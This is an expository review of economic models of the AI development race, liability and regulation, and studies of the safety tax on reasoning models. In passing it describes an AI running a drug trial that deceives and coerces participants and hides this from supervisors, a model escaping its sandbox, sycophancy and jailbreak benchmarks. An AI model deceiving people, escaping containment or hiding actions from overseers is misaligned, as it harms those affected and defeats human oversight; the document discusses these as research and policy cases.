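Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of developers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project rather than estimating them from data. Gan also assumed the 50% research share, the growth of compute, a discount rate of 3% a year and a prize worth half of the industry's final value, then set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would choose the 50% share. The figures for the race are therefore inputs to the model, which adds only the figures for the common rule. The comparison shows how much a common rule could achieve if the race were as dangerous as assumed, but it is not evidence for that assumption.

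Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule still lowers the chance, to 3.8%, but the reduction is 21 percentage points instead of 69.

The model is also meant to separate two causes of racing, the contest for the prize and each developer's disregard for its rivals' losses. The share of the danger that Gan attributes to each cause depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. But if developers first start counting their rivals' losses, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the improvement. Averaged over both orders, removing the contest accounts for 65%.

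The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the losses will accept three times as much danger for any given gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize. Fixing either problem alone therefore removes much of the danger, and most of the improvement is attributed to whichever problem Gan fixes first. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest accounts for 69% of the improvement if done first and 20% if done second, or 44% on average. If that chance is below about 11.8%, no contest, however strong or weak, reproduces the assumed race, because impatience and disregard for rivals' losses already push developers past a 50% research share.

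The split matters for who should set the trade-off, because a court could make one developer pay for losses it causes to others, but ending a contest requires something that affects every developer in it. Gan's model does not establish which remedy deserves priority, since the split changes so much with the assumed danger and the order of removal.

Gan also considers ending the race through openness. If every developer published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would bear the full danger of the research they shared. They would then slow to the pace of the common rule without being ordered to. In practice, developers would publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. The result is more useful as a demonstration that secrecy drives the race than as a proposal.

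Adding developers makes the race worse in Gan's model too. Two racing developers would spend 11% of their compute on capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four would spend 95% and face an 81% chance. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a fixed pool of resources, whereas each of Gan's developers brings its own compute. This agreement makes the conclusion somewhat more credible, although in both models the reward goes to whoever is first, and neither includes customers who would choose a safer supplier.

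### One careful developer, and audits without a speed limit

If one of Gan's three developers cuts its research share to 0.06%, the limit set by the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. A milder cut by one developer, to 10%, achieves 30% of the reduction from a 10% limit on all three.

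In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a firm that convincingly commits to going slowly leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, their response depends on how large the prize is relative to what every survivor keeps. Rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is relatively large, and by speeding up if it is relatively small. Gan's main case lies exactly on the boundary, so a small act of restraint by one developer has almost no effect on the others. Nobody has measured the prize, so a developer that hopes to lead by example can't be sure its rivals will follow.

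A promise by all three to keep to the common pace would not hold either, because each could still gain by breaking it. Gan applies this reasoning to the White House accord of September 2026, which requires controls and audits but does not limit speed. The accord does not slow the race in the model, because every developer can still choose its own research share and the reward for being first is unchanged.

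Audits could still reduce the danger by making developers do more safety work. If they raised every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Developers would use part of the added safety to go faster, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%. Audits might instead make each hour of safety research more productive. If safety knowledge accumulated 25% faster, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% at an unchanged pace, but developers would speed up and raise it to 66%.

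This is a strong argument against using the safety share in place of a speed limit, but the size of the effect is doubtful. If 25% of compute goes to safety and 75% to capability research, none is left to serve customers. That doesn't hurt the developers in the model, because they earn nothing from customers until the takeoff period ends. Real developers need revenue to pay for their chips, so they would probably speed up less. Gan acknowledges that service revenue could change both the pace and the effect on welfare. The model also doesn't measure how well audits work. An auditor that could stop a dangerous training run would in effect be setting a speed limit.

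### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If that is right, a developer will break any promise to slow down unless someone can punish it for doing so. The objection to this description is that it fits only some levels of risk.

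Suppose two developers each get nothing if neither builds a dangerous system. If one builds it safely, the builder gains 100 and the other loses 20. If both try, each is equally likely to win. In a catastrophe, each loses 400. When its rival is building, a developer always does better to build too, since staying out gives up the chance of winning and leaves the danger unchanged. When its rival is waiting, building is better only if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%. Above that, the developers are in what economists call a coordination game, where each would rather wait if it trusts the other to wait too.

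Below about 9%, each developer would rather they both race than both wait, so from their point of view there is no dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma arises only between 9% and 20%. Other payoffs would move these limits, but people who think the danger is very high would still have less reason to regard cooperation as hopeless.

Some developers talk as if they were in a coordination game. *Racing to Ruin* quotes Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Saying this doesn't commit him to a pause, so it is weak evidence of what he would do.

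*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when developers could slow down without a government. In its model, two firms continually adjust their speed between zero and one. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and in society's preparations, rises at a steady speed g, below the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, the danger can grow with the distance. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

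The firms can race at full speed or "pace" themselves by advancing in step with the threshold. Whether racing or pacing can last depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of danger that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, changing rate.

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β)**, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- **Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α**, either can last.
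- **Above (1 − g)α**, pacing can last and racing by both firms cannot.

Pacing means giving up a fraction 1 − g of the top speed. If both firms pace, each loses some growth from its own progress but suffers less harm from its rival's, so the net loss rate is (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows alone loses (1 − g)α. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two loss rates are 0.5 and 1. An effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so both firms would be better off pacing, but neither would slow down while it expected the other to keep racing.

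A trusted common rule could be very effective in this middle range, because it would only have to convince each developer that the others were slowing down, not force them all to act against their interests indefinitely. Public money for safety research could also help, since faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. But if capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader may keep racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

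Secrecy makes restraint harder. If each firm sees its rival's models only when they are deployed, after a fixed delay, either firm can build a lead before the other reacts. Restraint fails at any delay when the danger is low. At intermediate levels of danger, it lasts only if the delay is short enough, and when the danger is high enough, it can survive any delay. A requirement to report internal models promptly could therefore slow the race without prescribing how fast any firm develops its models.

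*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by the same economists, shows that transparency can also backfire. In this model, a firm that stops cannot start again, and danger comes only from development, so it ends when development stops. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, provided that racing becomes dangerous enough relative to its profits. If they learn this too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster.

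In an extension of the model, a rival may be irrational and never stop. If a firm thinks this likely enough, it never stops either, and disaster is certain. With somewhat more trust, two rational firms can agree to stop on the same date. Faster news of whether a rival has stopped may then undermine the agreement, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other stopped. Much faster news solves the problem by making it worthwhile to stop first. A common rule between companies or countries that distrust one another could therefore work worse with weak monitoring than with none.

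### When a larger catastrophe deters nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that the risk of catastrophe does not delay deployment, however large the loss would be. In its model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to succeed takes almost everything. If a deployment goes wrong, both lose the same amount, D. A player that waits expects its rival to deploy and expose it to the same loss, so D appears on both sides of the comparison between deploying and waiting, and cancels out.

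In Tan's model, players sometimes deploy even though the expected value is negative. Tan calls the conditions under which they do so the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as D increases. But in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, greater danger favours restraint. The difference comes mainly from what a developer expects its rival to do. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given, so waiting prevents nothing, while Fudenberg and Koh let the rival respond, so waiting can lower the danger. Tan's model is the better guide if developers cannot see or influence one another.

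The bleak result also assumes that the winner takes almost the entire prize, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes. The paper argues that a developer whose AGI does what the developer wants would still face other dangers, including catastrophic misuse and a gradual takeover by AI. Arriving first would then be worth less than racers assume, and they would lose less by waiting.

Tan proposes two remedies. When a deployment fails, both players lose D, but the player that deploys counts only its own loss. Making that player legally liable for the full 2D would eliminate the suicide region, as would giving the loser of the race a large enough share of the prize. No court could collect damages after human extinction. Tan replies that developers cannot know in advance how bad a failure will be, so liability for disasters that people survive would also discourage the carelessness that could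 lead to the worst ones. This may well work when both kinds of disaster have the same causes. But 2D covers only the two players' losses, and a developer that also had to compensate everyone else would owe much more.

Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the prize remains. OpenAI's decision to pause training in August 2026 after a model escaped its sandbox is some evidence against this, although a temporary pause by one company falls far short of ending a race.

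### The best pace for developers and for everyone else

Gan's common rule maximises the developers' combined payoff, and Gan warns that this is not the best outcome for society. The calculation leaves out what consumers gain and everything a catastrophe would destroy outside the industry. Developers who set the pace jointly would take account of one another's losses but could still ignore losses to everyone else.

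A small extension of Gan's formula shows how much this could matter. Let W be the present value of the finished AI, and let L be what outsiders already have and would keep if it never arrived, such as their lives and homes. Waiting delays W but not L, whereas a catastrophe destroys both. Society should therefore accept another month of delay if

V ≥ r × W/(W + L).

If L is nine times W, the required reduction in hazard falls from 0.25% a month to 0.025%. Society would then want slower development than the developers would choose together, and much slower development than any of them would choose alone.

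But outsiders who are waiting for a cure can also lose from delay, so the total loss from a month's delay could exceed r. A faster pace than the developers' joint choice might then be better for society. Consumers might also pay more if an agreement about research turned into an agreement about prices. Gan's common rule frees compute for customers, but the model doesn't include prices or demand, so it can't show that customers would be better off.

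The same gap affects whether developers will restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh describe danger as too low to sustain pacing when it is low compared with the profits from going faster, because the firms in their model lose only profits in a disaster. A 1% chance of catastrophe might be too small to slow two profitable companies but still far more than the public would accept. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they counted some of society's losses.

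## Models of customers, courts and regulators as a corrective

Customers can refuse to pay full price for an unsafe model, courts can award damages, and regulators can impose fines, all of which make the developer pay for other people's losses. Regulators can also require a minimum level of safety directly. Any of these measures could move a developer's safety share closer to the one that would be best for society, but they address different harms and depend on different information.

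### Customers who will pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* describes a provider that trains a model and sells access to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge agencies more for a model that makes fewer mistakes.

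The provider moves first by choosing how much safety training to do. It then bargains over a fee with each agency, and each agency decides whether to add safety training of its own. Finally, the agencies compete for travellers. For every sale, accidents cost an agency

b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where n is the provider's safety training and k is what the agency adds. The number b sets how costly accidents are, and β sets how quickly training reduces them. The provider's training helps every agency, but it fits each agency's work less well than the agency's own data would, and ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much of it carries over.

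An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. The industry as a whole gains nothing when a traveller switches agencies, so each agency invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. With five agencies, β at 1 and services halfway along the model's scale from unrelated to identical, each agency aims for about 53% more safety training. Competition led to less safety in the race models because the prize went to whoever was fastest, whereas a careless travel agency loses money straight away.

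But adding competitors can reduce safety. With the same numbers, going from two agencies to five lowers each agency's target by about 17%, because each one sells less and so saves less by making each sale safer.

The provider tends to invest too little, because bargaining leaves part of the gain from a safer model with the agencies. If the provider captures half of the gain through subscription fees and ρ is one half, it does about a quarter of the amount of safety training that would minimise the industry's costs while the agencies are still adding their own. The agencies make up the difference, so travellers are no less safe, but each agency pays separately for work that the provider could have done once. If the agencies have stopped adding training, the provider's shortfall reduces safety.

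This analysis covers everyday errors and expressly excludes catastrophes. Losses to outsiders, such as a pensioner defrauded with the model's help, affect the fee only if they damage a customer's reputation or lead to a penalty.

The main model counts even the travellers' losses only in part, because it leaves out harm for which nobody compensates them. When an appendix includes this harm, the best amount of safety training can fall. A safer chatbot is cheaper to use, so agencies use it more, which produces more of the errors that training cannot remove. If training can reduce most errors, counting the harm raises the best amount.

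### Making a developer pay for harm

Tort law lets people sue those who injure them. Suppose a $3 million safeguard lowers the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point, preventing $5 million of expected harm. A developer that would have to compensate the victims in full will pay for the safeguard even if no one orders it to, but will skip an $8 million safeguard that reduces the risk by the same amount.

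Legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants tort law to be the main way of governing frontier AI. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) responds to three lawyers and policy researchers who would use lawsuits only to fill gaps until regulation arrives. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the underlying law review article, explains why current US law falls short. Victims generally have to prove negligence, which means naming a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and courts do not accept "don't build the system" as one.

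Weil would make developers strictly liable, meaning they pay for harm even if they were careful. Courts already treat some unusually dangerous activities this way, and *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for new safety methods. Under negligence, a developer that has adopted the established methods is usually safe from lawsuits and gains little by inventing better ones.

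Which company pays for harm matters less. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, moving part of the businesses' existing liability to the provider affects only the provider's fee, which rises to cover the liability. Safety investment changes only if someone has to pay for harm that previously cost the companies nothing. But if the harm is mostly unavoidable, the extra liability can reduce safety investment, because it makes the whole business less profitable.

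Liability deters less as the possible harm grows. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose only the $50 billion it has, so its expected loss is $500 million. It therefore has reason to weigh only 5% of the expected harm, or 2.5% if victims could trace the damage to it only half the time. Tan's remedy of full liability therefore works only if someone survives to sue and the developer can still pay.

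Even when the victims and the courts survive, a developer may not be liable for a harm it helped cause. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts people. No court would hold Meta responsible. Liability therefore can't make a developer pay for the pressure its speed puts on rivals, which is a large part of the danger in the race models.

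### Damages for a near miss

Weil proposes to address the problem of scale by collecting the money before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have been far worse, the court would award punitive damages, on top of the victims' compensation, for the disaster that did not happen.

In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

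The example does not specify how often such a risk would lead to a lawsuit before the harm itself occurred. If every dangerous deployment led to a near miss, $2 billion would be the right award. If only one in ten did, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the court would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference. The rarer near misses are, the larger the award has to be, until it too exceeds what the developer can pay.

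Weil concedes that his scheme works poorly if developers expect few near misses. In a discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also accepts that developers might prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the large ones. He would therefore award punitive damages only where the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one.

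His other remedy is compulsory insurance, with the required cover rising as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. A developer could deploy a model only if it could buy an affordable policy or raise enough capital from investors instead. This would give a more cautious party a say in deployment, and the developer would start paying for the risk at deployment rather than after an accident. It would help most when executives underrate the danger. But an insurer can't lose more than its own capital either, so its premiums would not reflect the worst outcomes unless courts also charged for near misses.

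US law presents considerable obstacles. Courts require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation (the multiple in the drug trial is 200), and have no precedent for making a defendant pay for a harm that never occurred. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) announced a talk in which he was due to present the same combination of strict liability, insurance and punitive damages.

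### A minimum that lowers safety

A regulator can act before anyone is hurt, for example by setting a minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how such a minimum can make a product less safe. In its model, a general-purpose developer builds a system, and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. They agree in advance how to divide the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. For both, each further improvement costs more than the last.

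Suppose two companies split the revenue equally, a product with safety y earns y, and raising safety by x costs the company that does it x². Without regulation, each company raises safety by 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49 and places no requirement on the developer. The product is already at 0.5, but the rule makes it less safe. The developer can stop doing safety work altogether, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 by itself or abandon the product, and it still makes a tiny profit by complying. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

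With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the minimum itself, so safety can fall by nearly a quarter. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue than it saved by cutting its safety work, so it doesn't change its behavior. A minimum of 0.5 or above cannot reduce safety, because it requires the product to be at least as safe as it would have been without the rule.

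Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum will backfire as long as each company gets some of the revenue. The range of minimums that backfire widens as the developer's share grows. They also solve almost 50,000 versions of a game in which the companies choose performance as well as safety, and again find that some minimums just below the unregulated level backfire.

Regulating both companies works much better. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Neither company would do the extra work voluntarily, because each pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half of the revenue. A rule that binds both assures each company that the other will do its share. As in the race models, the companies might ask for such a rule, but it may not be strict enough to protect outsiders, whose losses the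 model leaves out.

The backfiring result depends on how the specialist responds when the developer does less safety work. Without a rule, the specialist in this model adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, so a developer that does less ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. The minimum forces the specialist to make up the shortfall. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the businesses make up any shortfall up to their usual target even without a rule, so a minimum below that target changes nothing. Whether a weak rule is harmful or merely useless depends on whether the companies that adapt frontier models would replace the developer's missing safety work without being required to.

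### Fines, audits and subsidies

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* also compares fines, audits and subsidies, assuming that officials enforce every rule perfectly. Fines for accidents make safety training more worthwhile, but they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. An audit that holds the provider to a minimum level of safety training never reduces the total done by the provider and the businesses, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

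Subsidies can raise both safety and profits, at the taxpayer's expense, but they have to go to the right company. While the businesses are still adding safety training, a subsidy to the provider mostly leads them to do less, and only a subsidy to the businesses raises the total. Once the businesses have stopped adding any, the subsidy has to go to the provider.

Like damages, a fine deters less when the harm exceeds what the developer owns. A government could instead tax AI risk in advance, as it can tax carbon emissions, but Weil points out that the two cases are nearly opposite. Carbon emissions are easy to measure, but it is very hard to trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Investigators can often trace an injury to a particular AI system, but nobody can reliably measure how much danger a training run adds. This favours making developers pay after the harm, except for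 disasters that nobody could pay for. In those cases an audit has an advantage, because it can stop a model before any harm occurs.

### When cheaper computing power buys safety

Separating safety spending from capability spending is difficult, so a government might prefer to change the price of something both need. Jones's proposed tax on AI chips would make compute dearer, while a subsidised public data centre would make it cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Performance raises a developer's chance of winning a race. Safety raises the odds that it avoids a disaster, which are

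s = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ (performance)^θ.

Here θ measures how much harder safety becomes as the system improves, and performance is proportional to (performance compute)^β. If a developer doubles its compute for both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). The odds therefore improve only if α, the return to safety work, is larger than θβ, the rate at which extra performance offsets that work.

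Suppose α and β are both one half, and a developer starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. If θ is 0.5, doubling all its compute raises that chance to about 91.5%. If θ is 2, the chance falls to about 86%. The developer could prevent the fall by putting more of the new compute into safety, but its rivals have cheaper compute too, and competing with them keeps it from moving enough. Among identical developers, cheaper compute increases safety when θ is below α/β and mainly increases speed when θ is above it. In the second case, a tax on compute would make everyone safer, even though developers would spend less on safety.

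A small subsidy to only one developer can make a disaster more likely by intensifying the race. A very large one makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without falling behind. This second result assumes that the prize for winning is fixed, so that a developer with no serious rival gains nothing by going faster. A subsidy that large would also mean that the government had in effect chosen the winner.

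Helping the more careful developer can fail too. If one developer expects to lose more from a disaster than its rival does, subsidising the careful one may push the careless one to cut corners to keep up. In many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues tried, subsidising the careless developer was safer, because it relieved the pressure on the company most likely to cut corners. They found these patterns by solving many examples on a computer and did not prove them in general. They also assumed that whoever sets the price knows how productive each developer is and what it believes about the danger.

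### What a regulator has to know

Real officials know much less than that, and each instrument requires someone outside the company to know something different.

| Instrument | What officials or courts need to know | A likely result of getting it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and damages | Who caused the harm and how large it was | Developers ignore harms that nobody can trace |
| Damages for a near miss | The chance of a disaster that did not happen | The award is far too small or bankrupts the developer |
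| Minimum standard | How safe products would be without it | Safety falls, or companies withdraw useful products |
| Audit | Which tests reveal dangerous behaviour | A dangerous model passes |
| Subsidy for safety work | Which work is safety, and how much outsiders gain | Public money pays for capability |
| Price of compute | Whether safety work keeps up with performance | The policy raises the risk it should lower |

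The earlier example of a single developer shows why the form of a rule matters when the developer knows more than the regulator. The developer chose to spend $25 million on safety, but $225 million would have been best for everyone. A regulator could order it to spend $225 million, or could pay two thirds of its safety costs, which is outsiders' share of the benefit at that level of spending. Either policy leads to the right amount of spending if the regulator's information is correct.

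Suppose the developer then discovers that its safety work is only half as effective as the regulator believes. The best amount to spend falls to about $56 million. The subsidised developer cuts its spending to that amount, but the order still requires $225 million. If the work turns out to be twice as effective as the regulator believes, the best amount is $900 million. The subsidised developer spends that much, while the regulated one stops at $225 million. With the subsidy, the regulator needs to know only what fraction of the benefit goes to outsiders, because the developer uses its own knowledge of how effective the work is to decide how much to spend. But the subsidy also rewards safety-washing. If the developer relabelled $90 million of capability work as safety, taxpayers would pay $60 million of it.

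A regulator that sets a minimum safety level has to know how safe the product would be without it. In the example from Laufer and colleagues, a regulator that believed the unregulated product would reach 0.4 might set a minimum of 0.45 and expect an improvement. Since the product would have reached 0.5, the rule would make it less safe. A minimum that is too high does not reduce safety in that example, and the companies abandon the product only if the minimum is above 2. A regulator unsure of the unregulated level would therefore do better to set a high minimum, or to regulate the developer as well as the specialist.

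Weil sees the shortage of information as a reason to prefer courts. Regulators have to estimate the danger before they write a rule, while a jury can learn from how a system failed. Under strict liability, the court also doesn't have to judge whether the developer took reasonable care. This argument is persuasive for ordinary injuries, but after a near miss the jury still has to quantify a catastrophe that never happened, and much of the evidence would come from the developer it is judging.

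*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) instead recommends that regulators start with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, and add specific rules as they learn more. It assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but lack the right incentives, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking.

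When regulation sets a broad principle, the developer first proposes how much safety is enough, and the regulator has to be able to reject that proposal. Schuett and colleagues therefore want close oversight by regulators and third parties, and an urgent effort to build regulators' expertise. Without that expertise, officials would have little basis for disagreeing with the developer, which would still largely decide the trade-off.

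## Measurements of how much capability safety costs

Researchers can find out whether safety and capability come in fixed or variable proportions by making a model safer and testing what else changes. The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the capability, money or time given up to make a model safer.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a subtraction:

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training,

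where both scores come from the same tests of general ability. If a model answers 70% of a set of science questions correctly before the training and 66% afterwards, the tax is 4 points. *SAVeR²* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning and counts the tax as zero if the score stays the same or rises.

With a tax of zero, the safer model is just as useful, so even a developer that cares only about profit has little reason to reject it. An infinite tax means that no sacrifice of capability can make the system safe, and the only safe choice is not to build it. Between these extremes, the tax depends on how much safety the developer wants. Teaching a model to refuse requests for nerve gas recipes barely reduces its usefulness, but teaching it to refuse every question about chemistry would make it useless to chemists. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, therefore fixes a safety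 target and then measures the capability lost in reaching it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the difficulty of adding a technique to a developer's existing training process.

### Safety training on reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working, often at length, before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of one such model, s1.1-32B, each on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful questions, with five passes through the set. They used DirectRefusal examples, which contain a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, for one version, and SafeChain examples, which contain long reasoning, for the other. They then tested both versions on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500), advanced science (GPQA) and 1,000 harmful questions that the model had not seen.

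| Version of the model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much better at mathematics and science, but also much more likely to give harmful answers. DirectRefusal almost eliminated those answers, but it reduced reasoning ability by more than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain halved them and lowered the reasoning score by 7 points. For each percentage point of harmful answers removed, the reasoning score fell by about half a point with DirectRefusal and about a quarter of a point with SafeChain. Both methods used the same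 model and the same number of examples, so the amount of capability lost for a given gain in safety is not fixed.

The trade-off between capability and safety also varied between models. After training on SafeChain, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1 point on GPQA, while its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Another model, LIMO, lost 8 points on GPQA after the same training, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost less because the SafeChain examples, written by a related model, resembled its usual output.

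They concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. DirectRefusal taught the model to think briefly, so it is not surprising that the model got worse at problems that need long thought. The training also took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, far less effort than a frontier developer would make. And the experiment counted a wide range of requests as harmful, including a question about a Spanish swear word, so the results are weak evidence about the cost of preventing serious harm.

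### Methods with a smaller tax

Later methods try to make a model safer without harming its existing capabilities. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model writes its own safety examples after researchers steer it towards refusing. On a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, this improved safety more than a common form of reinforcement learning did, with comparable reasoning and much less training time. *SAVeR²* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that can be checked automatically.

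*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning during safety training. It also cites work in which shorter reasoning examples gave a better balance of safety and reasoning. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, however, the short examples did the most damage, so length alone can't explain the safety tax.

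*Alignment Pretraining* intervenes much earlier, by supplementing the pretraining data with synthetic text meant to make the model behave better. It reports a marginal effect on general capabilities, and the method needs no new training algorithm.

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own methods on models well below the frontier. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier remedies reduced the safety tax but still left a slight loss of capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concluded that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other. Strong reasoning and reliable refusals can coexist, since the three safest of the 32 models compared in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) were all reasoning models.

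Developers will probably adopt a safeguard that barely reduces capability even if no rule requires it, so the case for outside pressure is stronger for safeguards that still reduce capability substantially. But somebody first has to find the safeguards with little effect on capability, and a public authority may do more good by funding that research than by ordering each developer to accept a large loss of capability.

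### When training on human preferences improved both

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Canale summarises the early results. OpenAI's InstructGPT got worse at some public language tests after this training, but mixing in more of the original pre-training greatly reduced the decline. In experiments with models of several sizes, RLHF lowered the scores of those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and raised the scores of those with 13 billion and 52 billion, a gain researchers called an "alignment bonus".

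Developers had a commercial reason to use RLHF even where it did not improve test scores, because people prefer a model that follows their instructions. The same training could also teach the model to decline harmful requests, so demand for a useful assistant helped fund some safety work.

But RLHF supplies only the kinds of safety that people reward when they compare answers. Canale cites research linking preference data to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A developer that relied on customers' preferences could therefore get a model that was more helpful but worse at correcting customers' mistakes.

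### Safety scores that rise with capability

If a safety score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a developer can report progress on safety without doing any extra safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often safety scores rise with capability. They combined the results of 12 capability tests on 26 chat models into one capability score for each model, using the weighted combination that captured the most variation between models (about 71%).

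Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and −100% means it is exactly reversed. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and they treated anything below 40% as low. In every row below, a higher score on the benchmark means a safer model.

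| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

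Scores on about half of the benchmarks largely tracked capability. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but also more sycophantic, so knowing what is right did not ensure good behaviour. More capable models also knew more that could help someone build a weapon, so a developer has to do extra work to keep that danger from growing.

The choice of formula can determine whether scaling looks like safety progress. When a well-calibrated model is 70% sure of its answers, it is right 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also improves when a model is right more often. A measure that isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of only 20.1%. A developer could therefore improve its Brier score by training a larger model that was no better calibrated.

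These correlations don't measure the alignment tax. That would require comparing models that differed only in their safety training, but these 26 models came from different developers and differed in many ways. The models are also old, and Llama-3 70B, one of the most capable in the set, is now far behind the frontier.

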